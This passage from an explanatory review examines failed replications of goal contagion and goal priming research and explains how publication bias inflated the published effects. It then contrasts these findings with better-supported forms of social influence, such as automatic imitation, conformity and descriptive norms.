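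As in the farm experiment, a message told students they could earn extra income if enough time was left after the next task, in which they clicked on particular characters in a grid. They then counted symbols for two minutes, and the more pages they completed, the more lottery tickets they received for a prize of €50. Both tasks gave students who had adopted the goal an obvious way to pursue it. The researchers waited until after both tasks to ask what the person in the story had been trying to achieve, so that the question couldn't reveal the goal beforehand.

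The students inferred the goal, but this had no detectable effect on what they did. Those who read about the supermarket job clicked slightly more slowly and completed slightly fewer pages than those who read about the internship. The researchers had excluded many people who could not be matched to their questionnaire or had misunderstood the question about the goal. When they included 78 of these people in a simpler comparison, the effects were still opposite to the prediction, at d = −0.12 for clicking and d = −0.15 for counting.

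With 378 people, the 95% intervals run from about −0.32 to 0.08 and from −0.35 to 0.05. In the farm experiment, the overall effect was about d = 0.39 on both measures. An experiment with 378 people would detect an effect of that size about 96% of the time, compared with about 42% for the original 83. Corcoran and colleagues also calculated that their clicking data were about seven times as probable if the story had no effect as if it had one, and their counting data about five times as probable. They describe this as moderate evidence for no effect.

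Money might be a poor choice of goal, since a cash prize could make everyone think of earning money and hide any effect of the story. The experiments by Brohmer and colleagues avoid this problem by studying helping instead. In the first, 126 online workers read about people helping others, for example by stopping to pick up a stranger's papers on the way to a meeting, or read versions in which nobody needed help. They were then asked to do some unpaid work for a student without funding. Reading about helpers had almost no effect on whether people agreed or how much work they did.

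The next two experiments were preregistered and used short films instead of stories, in case text was too weak. In one, 162 people played a computer game in which they steered a character towards a treasure while another player sometimes got stuck behind a gate. Participants had a spare key and could let the other player out while losing almost nothing themselves. Those who had seen the films about helping did not open the gate more often. Most participants doubted that the other player was human, which weakens the test. But people who had earlier shown more concern for others in a task about dividing resources did open the gate more often, so the game measured some real differences in helpfulness.

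The third experiment, with 371 people, used the unpaid work again and added a film about a blue whale, in which nobody helped anyone. Of the people who watched the whale film, 71% agreed to help the student, compared with 59% of those who watched people being helpful. The two groups did about the same amount of work. Brohmer and colleagues pooled the three experiments without the whale group (519 people) and estimated a correlation of 0.01 between seeing help and giving it. The upper end of the interval was below 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

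Brohmer and colleagues also asked participants in both film experiments what the people on screen had wanted to do. Those who saw the films about helping recognised the goal far more often than those who saw the ordinary scenes, so the result can't be explained by saying that nobody understood the films. The participants who recognised the goal more often did not help more in either experiment.

Wessler and Hansen tested a third goal, doing well at university. In their first main experiment, 221 female students read online about either a studious or a sociable Anita and wrote five sentences about her. They then rearranged letters into words in a test that supposedly predicted academic success. Students who read about the studious Anita should have found more words if they had caught her goal. They found 13.5 on average, compared with 14.3 for those who read about the sociable Anita, a difference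 well within what chance could produce.

The participants were also more suspicious than the theory would suggest. In 2004, Aarts and colleagues reported that none of their participants guessed the purpose of the experiments. In Wessler and Hansen's first pilot, 23 of 67 suspected that the story was meant to affect what they did next. Changing the cover story and recruiting fewer psychology students reduced this to 13 of 221 and 12 of 220 in the main experiments. Some of these people said they thought of the connection only when they read the question about it. Still, Aarts and colleagues may have found no suspicion partly because they questioned participants less closely.

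### When contagion is supposed to happen

Goal contagion may still happen under certain conditions, even if the average effect is zero. Corcoran and colleagues separate conditions that should make a goal easier to infer, such as visible effort, from conditions that should make people more likely to adopt it, such as its value to them. This makes the claims easier to test, because researchers should be able to detect whether a condition helps people infer a goal even if nobody acts on it.

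Visible effort had little effect in the experiments by Corcoran and colleagues. In some versions of the supermarket story, the student is prepared to work evenings and weekends. In the first experiment, with 160 people, this seemed to make readers slightly more likely to infer the money goal (p = .08). The second experiment had more than twice as many people, which should have made a real effect clearer, but the result was about as uncertain (p = .06). In the third experiment, effort made no detectable difference to inference or behaviour. The doors in the cartoon by Dik and Aarts may have been a stronger cue, but none of these later experiments used them.

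More studies have tested whether it matters how much the observer values the goal, though each used a different measure. Aarts and colleagues asked whether students had enough money. Corcoran and colleagues asked how important, valuable and attractive earning money was. Students who rated it highly were not significantly more affected by the story, although the result for clicking speed leaned in the predicted direction (p = .14). Brohmer and colleagues used the task about dividing resources, and in all three of their experiments, seeing others help had no more effect on generous people than on selfish ones. Together, the two later studies are evidence against a general rule that people catch the goals they value. They did not retest the 2004 finding by Aarts and colleagues, because a student who values money highly may already have enough of it.

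The evidence on closeness gives more support to contagion. Wessler and Hansen describe an experiment by Loersch and colleagues (2008) in which people watched racquetball players, supposedly from their own university or another one, either cooperate or compete. The viewers then imagined coaching a football team and chose between cooperative and competitive strategies. Their choices matched the players' behaviour only if the players supposedly came from their own university. Leander and Shah (2013) found a similar effect for closeness in time. People worked harder after reading about a friend with a deadline the next day than after reading about a friend whose deadline was weeks away. However, Wessler and Hansen note that these experiments made the goals relatively explicit, which leaves less for the observer to infer.

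Wessler and Hansen asked whether distance could also help. According to construal-level theory, people think about distant things more abstractly, which includes thinking about why someone does something and not just how. Watching from a distance should therefore make it easier to see the goal behind an action. But the goals of people close to us may matter more to us, which should make us more likely to adopt them. In their first main experiment, Wessler and Hansen tested the abstract-thinking idea by having the students explain either why or how they did six everyday things before reading about Anita. This made no difference to how many words they found afterwards.

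The second experiment, run in a Salzburg laboratory, introduced Anita as a student at either the University of Salzburg or the University of Vienna. If she studied in Salzburg, readers of the studious story found 15.3 words and readers of the sociable story found 13.3. If she studied in Vienna, readers found 13.9 words after the studious story and 15.2 after the sociable one. This reversal was significant (p = .027), and Wessler and Hansen conclude that people catch goals more readily from those who are socially close.

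This is the best result for contagion in the preregistered experiments, but the difference between the two Salzburg groups was not significant on its own (p = .076), so it doesn't show contagion from the Salzburg student. About two-fifths of the overall pattern comes from the Vienna groups, where the studious Anita seemed to make readers do worse. If distant people's goals just matter less to us, she should have had no effect there. Excluding participants who suspected an influence raised the p-value for the whole pattern to .062. Readers also rated academic success as no more important when Anita was from Salzburg, so the proposed explanation has no direct support.

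Closeness is therefore the only one of these conditions supported by a later preregistered experiment. The finding that people ignore goals pursued in unacceptable ways comes from one experiment with 72 men, and none of the three later teams tested it. Corcoran and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had closely repeated any of the published goal contagion experiments. Researchers had instead added further conditions, including gratitude and social power, to an effect that other laboratories had not yet confirmed.

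### Whether the changes explain the failures

None of the three later teams exactly repeated any of the 2004 experiments. A defender of goal contagion could therefore reply that the new stories were weaker or the new participants unsuitable. Corcoran and colleagues allow that the effect may have unknown constraints, or that some goals may be contagious only to some people.

Weaker stories do not seem to explain the result in Graz. Reading about the job rather than the internship raised the share of people there who named the money goal by 75 percentage points, compared with 85 for the farm story in the Dutch pilot. If only people who infer a goal can adopt it, the overall effect should shrink roughly in proportion, from d = 0.39 to about 0.34. That is still far above the upper ends of the Graz intervals, 0.08 and 0.05.

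A defender could answer that naming a goal when asked is different from inferring it automatically, and that only automatic inference leads to contagion. Dik and Aarts took this view when they found that viewers' statements about the big ball's intentions did not account for the effect on their willingness to help. This would explain why so many people in Graz could name the goal without acting on it. But it also undermines the Dutch pilot, which showed only that students could name Johan's goal. Researchers would also need a measure of automatic inference that doesn't respond to merely thinking about money.

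The objection about participants is harder to dismiss. In the 2004 study, the effect appeared only among students who said they were short of money, almost two-thirds of the sample. When Corcoran and colleagues asked students in Graz a version of the same question, about two-thirds of the answers fell in the lowest third of the scale for need. They therefore dropped the question, so nobody knows how many students in the final experiment were short of money.

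A rough calculation shows how few needy students the objection requires. Suppose the story affects only needy students, with a d of about 0.9, as the Dutch clicking results suggest. The average effect is then 0.9 multiplied by the share of needy students, so a share of one in ten would produce 0.09, just above the interval for clicking. The Dutch effect could therefore have gone undetected in Graz only if fewer than about one student in ten was short of money. If the true effect on needy students is 0.3, the share could be as high as a quarter. The Graz result is thus compatible with contagion among people who badly need money, but with at most a very small average effect among students in general.

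Need for money also can't explain the results for the other goals. Many of the people who watched strangers being helped already cared about others, and the students who read about Anita had a practical interest in doing well at university. The later experiments on money, helping and academic success found no overall tendency for people to take up a goal they had seen someone else pursue. The experiments on money and helping also established that people had understood the goal.

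Needy students remain the clearest untested case. A fair test would give the original farm story to several hundred students who had said days earlier that they didn't have enough to live on, and would promise them paid work at the end.

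## Why the published record overstated the effects

Small experiments and a preference for significant results can produce a literature full of large reported effects even when the true effect is tiny or zero. They could explain, without any cheating, why the original experiments on goal priming and goal contagion reported large effects that mostly disappeared in later ones.

### What small experiments do to a small effect

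Suppose 1,000 psychologists each run the envelope-stuffing experiment with 40 people per group, roughly the size of the first experiments on achievement words and on the farm story. Suppose also that the farm story makes people work a little harder, with a true effect of d = 0.15. In groups this small, chance typically shifts the observed effect by about 0.22 in either direction (the standard error). An observed effect must exceed about 0.45, three times the true effect, to be significant. About 93 of the 1,000 psychologists will find one that large, and about four will find a significant effect in the wrong direction, so the power is about 10%.

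The average effect among the 93 successes is about 0.55, and this average hardly depends on the true effect. If the story did nothing, about 25 psychologists would still get a significant result in the predicted direction, and their average would be 0.53. If the true effect were 0.30, about 260 would, and their average would be 0.58. Someone who reads only the successes therefore can't tell from the average which of the three cases is real.

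Publishing some of the failures doesn't help much. If journals publish all 93 successes and one in ten of the failures, about half of the published studies will report no significant effect, but the published average will still be about 0.33, more than twice the true effect. The remedy is a bigger experiment. One with about 700 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, and selection would do little harm because the significant results would average only about 0.17.

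Unpublished failures probably don't explain everything, though. At about 10% power, there would be almost ten failed experiments for every success, which is a lot of wasted work. Flexible analysis makes successes more common. Suppose each psychologist records five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one supports the prediction. If the true effect on each is 0.15, the chance of at least one success rises from 9% to about 39%, so there are fewer than two failures for every success. If the story has no effect, the chance rises from 2.5% to about 12%. Real outcomes are usually related, since people who start quickly also tend to finish quickly, so measuring several raises the chance of a success by less than this. But researchers can also exclude participants, stop collecting data when the result looks good, or focus on a subgroup.

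In the farm experiment, the effect was more than twice as large among students who were short of money as among all the students. Aarts and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look at this subgroup, but without a preregistered plan, a reader can't know how many other subgroups a researcher might have looked at.

### The goal contagion studies together

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For their meta-analysis of goal contagion, Brohmer and colleagues searched four databases in spring 2018, followed up references, and added unpublished studies. They kept a result only if nobody named the goal, the participants were adults, and the participants could not simply repeat the action they had observed. This left 48 effects from 4,751 people. Some were effects on whether the goal was active in people's minds, and others were effects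 on whether people pursued it or intended to.

The 48 effects averaged g = 0.30, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.40, and the 26 effects on actual behaviour gave the same average. But the 35 effects from ordinary publications averaged 0.42, while the 13 from unpublished studies and registered reports averaged −0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.08.

Within each group, the results varied little more than chance would produce. Brohmer and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on whether people read a text or watched a film, how many people would normally pursue the goal, and how strongly the control condition contrasted with it. None of these made a clear difference once they accounted for publication status. Whether a study measured activation or pursuit didn't matter either, which surprised them. Activation comes first in the claimed chain, and some people should drop out before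 they act, so the effects on activation should be larger.

The published results are also oddly uniform, given that the studies dealt with goals from dieting to casual sex and used very different procedures even for the same goal. Brohmer and colleagues think the evidence favours the explanation that researchers have consistently reported their results selectively. The other possibility they see is that goal contagion is so dependable that it appears whatever researchers do. The example of the 1,000 psychologists shows how selective reporting could produce this uniformity, since significant results from experiments of similar size have similar averages even when the true effects differ.

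However, the studies behind the averages of 0.42 and −0.01 differ in more than publication status. Brohmer and colleagues asked other laboratories for unpublished studies and received none, so all the unpublished results came from their own laboratory in Graz. The meta-analysis includes the Graz experiments on money and helping, so the average of −0.01 doesn't independently confirm their results. The unpublished studies also had more participants and sometimes used goals that no published study had tried, such as physical activity. A defender of goal contagion could argue that the Graz laboratory happened to choose goals that aren't contagious.

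Another weakness is that two trained coders often disagreed about which numbers to take from an article. Despite a detailed coding scheme, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall average was about the same with either coder's numbers, so the disagreement probably didn't distort the result much. But if trained readers can't agree which comparison in a paper tests goal contagion, the theory doesn't specify clearly enough what counts as a test.

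### Correcting for missing studies

Statisticians have several ways to estimate what the average effect would be if every result were available, and most start from the relation between a study's size and its result. If journals published everything, the results of small studies would scatter widely on both sides of the true effect, and those of large studies would stay close to it. If small studies with weak results are missing, the remaining small studies will show larger effects on average than the large ones, which is the pattern Brohmer and colleagues found. They applied six corrections, both to the 48 effects and to a wider set of 71 chosen by looser criteria.

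| Correction | 48 effects (95% interval) | 71 effects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trim and fill | 0.33 (0.22 to 0.43) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.26) |
| PET (a related method, PEESE, for the 71 effects) | −0.12 (−0.35 to 0.11) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| Selection model | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.32) | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |
| P-uniform | 0.21 (−0.05 to 0.41) | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.32) |
| P-uniform* | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.29) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25) |
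| Hybrid method | 0.11 (0.001 to 0.23) | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.18) |

Trim and fill removes the small studies with the largest effects until the rest are symmetrical, and finds their centre. It then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each around that centre. This works if the missing studies are the ones with the lowest effects, but journals are more likely to reject a study because its result isn't significant than because its effect is low. Methodologists have criticised the method. The estimate of 0.33 is higher than the uncorrected average of 0.30, presumably because most of these corrections are meant for ordinary publications, whose average was 0.42.

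The precision-effect test (PET) fits a straight line relating effects to their standard errors. The corrected estimate is the effect the line predicts when the standard error is zero, as it would be in an infinitely large study. In the goal contagion data, the effect rises by 2.45 for each unit of standard error. If a prime did nothing and journals published only the successes, the published effects would average about 2.4 standard errors, so the slope is close to what selection alone would produce. But small studies can also have larger effects because researchers who expect a large effect may recruit fewer people. In that case, PET would correct too much. PET also extends the line beyond the largest study, which is why its interval is so wide.

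A selection model estimates how much less likely a nonsignificant result is to be published, then gives the published nonsignificant results more weight to compensate. In the example with one in ten failures published, each published failure should count ten times, and the average would return to 0.15. In practice, researchers have to estimate that fraction from the published studies, which may include few failures.

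P-uniform uses only the significant results. If a prime does nothing, a p-value close to .04 is as likely as one close to .01, whereas a real effect produces more very small p-values. The method estimates the effect size that best fits the observed pattern. Flexible analysis can bias this estimate, because a researcher who stops looking as soon as a result is significant will report many p-values just below .05. P-uniform* also uses the nonsignificant results. The hybrid method treats published results as selected for significance and unpublished ones as a complete set, so here it relies heavily on the Graz studies.

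The estimates range from −0.12 to 0.33 because each method relies on a different assumption about which studies are missing, but most of them are compatible with the same true effect. An effect of 0.07 would fall inside every interval for the 48 effects except the one from trim and fill, and inside the interval for the unpublished studies. The data can't distinguish a very small effect from none. Brohmer and colleagues suggest that researchers plan for an effect of about 0.15. At that size, between 17 and 22 people would have to observe the behaviour for one of them to be influenced by it. Brohmer and colleagues recommend at least 1,102 participants in total, which is fewer than 700 per group because they assume a test for an effect in only one direction.

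### The case for a real average effect

The most thorough defence of priming comes from Dolores Albarracín, co-author of the experiment on high and low achievement motivation, and her colleagues. They argue that one failed replication is weak evidence about a field that has used many procedures, and that the field should be judged by combining all its results. Their first meta-analysis, by Weingarten and colleagues, covered 352 measurements of how words naming an action or a goal affected what people did. The average effect size was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model.

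Weingarten and colleagues tested several ways in which missing studies might have produced this average. They calculated that at least 36,000 unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to make the average nonsignificant, far more than psychologists could have run. This is good evidence that unpublished failures don't cancel the effect completely. But far fewer could halve it, and the calculation doesn't account for flexible analysis.

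They also used two versions of trim and fill. One added nine missing studies and lowered the average to about 0.31, and the other added 58 and lowered it to 0.21. They preferred the first because statisticians recommend the second only when more than a quarter of the studies seem to be missing. Both averages were still clearly above zero. But the unpublished studies averaged only about 0.12, while the published ones averaged about 0.40 even after this correction.

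Their best evidence that some of the effects are real comes from a p-curve, which uses the same reasoning as p-uniform. There were more very small p-values than selection alone could produce if every prime did nothing. However, the curve was flatter than even 33% power would produce, so the studies were badly underpowered. A mixture of a few real effects and many false ones could produce this pattern, so we can't tell from the p-curve which primes work.

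The classic experiments were too small to reliably detect even the average effect of 0.33. With 40 people per group, they would detect it only about 30% of the time. *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, a replication of a goal priming experiment, similarly concludes from the meta-analysis that if the effects are real, earlier studies probably overestimated them, and only large studies are likely to reproduce them.

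#### Whether valued goals prime more strongly

If primes work by starting a goal, they should work better on people who want the outcome. Weingarten and colleagues found this pattern. Some studies had made a goal more or less valuable, for example by offering a bigger reward, or had compared people who already valued it to different degrees. The average effect was 0.63 where the goal had a higher value, 0.33 where nobody had varied its value, and −0.06 where it had a lower value. As the theory also predicts, the effect survived a delay in which people had no chance to satisfy the goal, averaging 0.33 without the delay and 0.34 after it.

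Selective publication can inflate the difference between valued and unvalued goals as well as the average effect. Researchers who vary the value of a goal usually expect it to matter, and their study is easier to publish if it does. Weingarten and colleagues also had coders rate how valuable the behaviour was to participants in all the studies, including those that were not about value. The average effect was 0.41 for high value and 0.30 for low value, and the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for other features of the studies. Studies designed to find an effect of value probably exaggerated it.

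*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023, again with Albarracín), a later and larger meta-analysis, reproduced only half of the pattern. It covered 862 effects from 351 studies, including studies that used pictures as well as words, and primes that don't name a behaviour, such as money, God and stereotypes. When researchers had lowered the value of a goal, primes that named a behaviour had an average effect of −0.45, meaning that people did less of it. When researchers had raised the goal's value, the average was 0.40, hardly different from the 0.38 when they had left it alone. Dai and colleagues suggest that people hold back from a primed behaviour once it becomes less worthwhile. This is some evidence that motivation matters, but the theory also predicts a stronger response when people want something more, and raising a goal's value made little difference.

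#### How far the average survives correction

Dai and colleagues found an average effect of 0.37 overall, 0.39 in published reports and 0.26 in unpublished ones. This gap was smaller than the one in the goal contagion studies. PET lowered the average to 0.15, and PEESE, a related method that fits a curve, lowered it to 0.29. For primes that name a behaviour, the group that includes goal priming, the PET estimate was 0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

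The estimates from Dai and colleagues' selection models depended almost entirely on the kind of selection assumed. The corrected average is 0.27 if journals strongly prefer significant results in either direction, but 0.03 (not significantly different from zero) if they strongly prefer significant results that support the prediction. Dai and colleagues favour the first assumption because their collection includes both negative and positive effects.

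That is a weak reason, since chance will produce some negative effects in any large collection. The choice also strongly affects the estimate. If journals accept significant results in both directions equally, they will publish as many backward effects as forward ones for a prime that does nothing, and the average will be zero. A positive average would then have to come from a real effect. Priming researchers nearly always predict a direction, so selection for supportive results is more plausible, though it may not have been as severe as the estimate of 0.03 assumes.

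Dai and colleagues rely most on another method, by Mathur and VanderWeele, which let them vary how strongly journals are assumed to prefer significant results. Even if a significant result is 10,000 times as likely to be published, the average effect is still 0.14. At that ratio, the calculation almost ignores the significant results and averages the others. This is a serious argument for a real effect, because if primes did nothing and selection depended only on significance, the nonsignificant results should average about zero.

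But a nonsignificant result can still have been selected for publication. In the farm experiment, the overall differences were positive but not significant, and the journal published them alongside a striking result for the students who needed money. A meta-analyst who enters the overall difference counts it as a published failure, although the paper presented it as part of a success. Journals may also accept results that just miss significance, which would again make the published failures too positive.

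### Goals at work and reminders of money

In 2021, Chen, Latham and two colleagues claimed that goal primes improve performance at work. In one of the studies they cited, call centre employees raised nearly 30% more money after seeing a photograph of a woman winning a race. The average of eight effects from field studies, with 357 people in total, was d = 0.68, higher than in laboratory experiments.

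David Shanks and Miguel Vadillo responded to Chen and colleagues in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*. They compare the 0.68 effect of goal priming with the average effect of giving people an explicit goal, which was 0.34 in a meta-analysis of 384 effects from more than 16,000 people. It would be strange if showing people a photograph of a runner helped them twice as much as telling them what to aim for. Chen and colleagues had not reported any tests for publication bias.

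The choice of studies was also hard to understand. According to Shanks and Vadillo, Chen and colleagues left out six effects that met their own description of a field study, including one from an experiment almost identical to the one with the runner. But Chen's team included a study in which commuters at a station had to think of uses for a coat hanger, a task that doesn't really measure performance at work.

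Shanks and Vadillo made a new selection of 13 effects, measured in 683 people. They found signs of publication bias and low power, and concluded that the evidence does not demonstrate goal priming in the workplace. The selection averages about 53 people per effect. A study with that many people, split into two equal groups, would detect an effect as large as an explicit goal's only a little more than one time in five.

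The record on money priming is similar. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) combined 246 experiments and found an average effect of g = 0.31, along with several signs of publication bias. Shanks and Vadillo report that, in the same meta-analysis, 62% of the standard studies had positive results, compared with 11% of the preregistered ones.

Lodder and colleagues disclose another way that selection can enter an average. When a study predicted that money would affect only some people, such as those with high social status, their main analysis used the result for those people to avoid underestimating the effect. They put an analysis that included the other groups in an appendix. If the original researchers had chosen the group after looking at the data, that choice would bias the average in the main analysis. Always using whole samples would avoid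 this problem, but would miss an effect that occurs only in some people.

### Whether correction can replace new experiments

Dai and colleagues conclude that their results should reassure psychologists, and that the field is moving from whether priming exists to how it works. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who studies replicability, disagreed in *Priming*, an August 2026 post on his blog, Replication Index. The post has not been peer reviewed, and he writes that two journals were not interested in a critique. He mainly argues that selective reporting biases a meta-analysis of the reported studies, and that adding more such studies makes the average more precise without reducing that bias.

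Schimmack also objects that an average above zero doesn't show that any particular prime works reliably. He says the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be negative, though he gives no figures. The variances that Dai and colleagues report imply that about 95% of true effects lie between −0.4 and 1.15. A defender of priming can accept this, since priming may have real effects that vary between experiments.

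However, failed replications count against this defence. If true effects vary that widely around an average of 0.37, about one in seven should be above 0.8. An experiment with 40 people per group would detect an effect of 0.8 about 94% of the time. Independent teams have repeated 35 priming findings, so about five should have been easy to reproduce, but none of the repeats succeeded. The teams may have chosen unusually weak findings, but selection and flexible analysis more likely produced much of the apparent variation.

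Even if the average effect were real, it would not prove the claim about awareness. Schimmack notes that about 84% of the effects came from primes that people could see, and only about 38% from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed. Dai and colleagues think that few participants guessed the purpose because priming is subtle, but this assumes part of what the experiments were supposed to show. People may respond to a visible word because they take it as a hint about what the experimenter wants.

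The disagreement predates these meta-analyses. Weingarten and colleagues quote an email, leaked in 2012, in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned that unreported failures undermined two of the field's main methods, conceptual replication and meta-analysis. They also quote Bargh, who wrote the same year that meta-analysis could answer questions about replicability. Both sides accept that journals have favoured positive results, but they disagree about whether statistical methods can correct for this bias or whether new preregistered studies are needed.

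In the meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues, the preregistered studies had an average effect of 0.02, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the rest. Dai and colleagues reply that 13 effects from three reports are too few to decide anything. They add that most of these were replications, and that researchers who repeat a study also make choices that can produce a false failure. Journals might also prefer failed replications to successful ones, which would bias the record toward understating the effects. Other defenders of the priming research have complained that some replications went through little or no peer review, or copied the original procedure without recreating its psychological conditions.

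Dai and colleagues are right that 13 effects can't exclude a small effect. But the independent repeats that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected also averaged almost exactly zero. That collection may not be representative either, but it would take a strong bias towards failed repeats to bring an average effect of 0.37 down that far. Schimmack also reasonably accuses Dai and colleagues of a double standard, since they treat older positive results as evidence of priming but explain away preregistered failures.

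The corrections are good evidence that the published averages are too high, but much weaker evidence on whether the true average is 0.15 or zero. The answer depends on how researchers and journals selected the results, which nobody recorded. A preregistered study avoids this problem if the researchers report the result whatever it is. Dai and colleagues call for large preregistered experiments to test how primes work. The laboratories that repeated the professor study tested 4,493 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.15 almost every time. A collaboration of that size could test a single goal prime, ideally one that its defenders had chosen in advance.

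## What people reliably take over from others

Most attempts to replicate goal priming and goal contagion failed, but psychologists have much better evidence for other kinds of social influence, such as copying movements, repeating a majority's answer, learning from what happens to others and working towards assigned goals. Goal contagion is a stronger claim than any of these because it requires people to take on someone else's goal without intending to. The better-supported effects usually involve either unintended influence or taking on a goal, but not both. For example, people imitate movements automatically but copy only the movement, and they knowingly take on a goal when they follow an instruction.

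### Movements

Suppose Anna is holding down two keys with her index and middle fingers. She has to lift her index finger when a "1" appears on the screen and her middle finger when a "2" appears. The number appears between the fingers of a photographed hand, and at the same moment one of those fingers seems to lift. Anna has no reason to follow the hand, but she will usually respond a little faster if it lifts the same finger she has to lift. Psychologists call this automatic imitation.

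Emiel Cracco and colleagues pooled 226 experiments on automatic imitation in 2018 and found an average effect of 0.95, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.02. This isn't comparable with the effect sizes for goal priming, because they divided the difference between matching and non-matching trials by how much that difference varies from person to person, whereas d for two separate groups depends on how much people vary in general. *Little evidence for cultural differences in automatic imitation* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 408 people in the United States and Vietnam. Participants took 552 milliseconds on average to respond when the hand they saw lifted the same finger as they did, and 578 when it lifted the other one. That is an effect of about 0.7 on the scale Cracco and colleagues used, but only about 0.2 relative to the ordinary spread of reaction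 times. The effect is easy to reproduce because researchers compare each person with themselves over many trials, as Payne and colleagues did in their gambling experiments.

Part of the effect comes from where the movement appears rather than from imitation. People respond faster to anything that moves on the same side as their own response, and a matching finger is often on that side. Genschow and colleagues separated the two influences in a second experiment, with 4,447 people in 22 nations, by showing the hand in mirror image on half the trials. Seeing a movement on the same side made people about 44 milliseconds faster. Seeing the matching finger move made them about 6 milliseconds faster, or about 10 if it was also on the same side, and this same-side result appeared in every nation. Automatic imitation is therefore real, as the review *Automatic Imitation* (Heyes, 2011) had concluded,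 but much smaller than the simple version of the task suggests.

People in these experiments keep responding to the numbers rather than adopting a goal from the hand. In the larger experiment, they lifted the wrong finger on only about 8% of trials. Cracco and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger for movements without a goal than for goal-directed ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people were picking up goals. The finger task may not measure a general tendency to copy others, either. *Mimicry and automatic imitation are not correlated*, a 2017 paper by Genschow and colleagues, compared the task with mimicry, in which people copy the mannerisms of someone they are watching, and found that people who imitated more in the task did not mimic more.

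### A majority's answer

Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s are the best-known demonstration that people conform. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated them with 210 students in Bern. Each student sat in a row with five others who were secretly working for the researchers. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line, and the student answered fifth. In six of the ten rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer.

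Students gave the wrong answer in 33% of those rounds, and almost never did when the others were right. Asch had found a rate of 36.8% among 123 people, and Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996) found an average of 25% across 44 close replications. The rate in Bern ranged from 10% in one round to 47% in another, so the average depends a good deal on which lines the researchers choose.

Franzen and Mader offered about half the students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, which lowered the share of wrong answers to 25%. Earlier studies of payment had conflicting results. Robert Baron and colleagues found in 1996 that money roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. When Syon Bhanot and Charles Williamson (2020) displayed the most popular answer to trivia questions, people chose it more often if they were paid for correct answers. These results make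 sense if people conform sometimes to avoid standing out and sometimes because they don't know the answer. Payment would make people less willing to give an answer they can see is wrong, but would give those who don't know the answer more reason to rely on others.

The students also answered five political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power. On each question, the rest of the group said yes for some students and no for others. On average, students were 38 percentage points more likely to say yes when the group said yes than when it said no. If some students repeat the group's answer and the rest give their own opinion, this difference equals the share who repeat it. By that measure, conformity was about as common for opinions as for lines.

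These figures describe what people say in front of a group, which may not be what they believe. To test this, researchers have let some participants answer privately. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that the others still answer in public, and that this difference could itself change the participant's answers. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) studied a longer, face-to-face discussion of a local political issue in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*. After the discussion, 38% of participants changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information against it. But the study had only 58 participants, and people in a discussion hear arguments as well as feel pressure.

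Mallinson and Hatemi also write that repeats of Asch's work have had varying success, and that results were mixed when the task was more ambiguous than comparing lines. The basic line experiment has a better record. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 repeat in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which 59% of participants conformed at least once. Participants conformed more when the majority came from their own group.

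Conformity also persists when some participants guess the purpose of the experiment. In Bern, 24 students said afterwards that the experiment was about group pressure or conformity, and excluding them hardly changed the results. The results can be explained without assuming that the students adopted a new goal. They presumably already wanted to be right and to avoid embarrassment, and the group gave them a reason to pursue those goals by changing their answers.

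### What happens to other people

Albert Bandura argued that people learn by watching what others do and what consequences they face. In his experiments with Dorothea and Sheila Ross in the early 1960s, young children watched an adult attack an inflatable doll and later attacked it in the same ways. Children who watched the adult on film imitated the attacks about as much as those who watched in person.

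In 1965, Bandura varied the ending of the film. Children who saw the adult punished copied fewer of the attacks than children who saw the adult rewarded or saw no consequences. When he then offered all the children treats for showing him what the adult had done, the difference largely disappeared. The children had evidently learned how to perform the attacks whichever ending they saw. The ending gave them an expectation about what would follow and affected whether they used what they had learned.

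Among the better-supported findings, the doll experiments come closest to goal contagion. As Corcoran and colleagues note, the children also attacked the doll in ways they had not seen, for instance by pointing a toy gun at it. Kicking a doll and aiming a gun at it could both serve a goal of harming it, so perhaps the children had adopted that goal. But an adult who hits a doll without anyone objecting also shows that rough play is allowed, and a child who already enjoys rough play needs only that permission to attack the doll. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling all the children beforehand that they may play as roughly as they like, then checking whether the film still makes a difference.

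### What most people are said to do

A descriptive norm is information about what most people do. In a field experiment, Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius (2008) put cards in hotel bathrooms asking guests to reuse their towels. About 35% of guests did so when the card appealed to the environment, compared with 44% when it said that most guests reused theirs.

Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter repeated the experiment in two German hotels in 2014. Both kinds of card increased reuse compared with no card, but the norm worked no better than the environmental appeal. Guests at these hotels already reused their towels often, which left less room for improvement. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the available towel studies in 2016, they concluded that the data as a whole favoured the norm, although some individual studies did not.

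Hunt Allcott (2011) analysed much larger experiments, covering about 600,000 American households, some of which received letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The letters reduced consumption by about 2%. They also contained tips on saving energy, so the comparison with neighbours may not explain the whole reduction.

A norm of this kind describes what people usually do and suggests a rule to follow. The message is clear because it names the behaviour, usually includes a request for it, and reaches people where they can act on it. Even so, the effects are modest and sometimes absent.

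### Goals people accept knowingly

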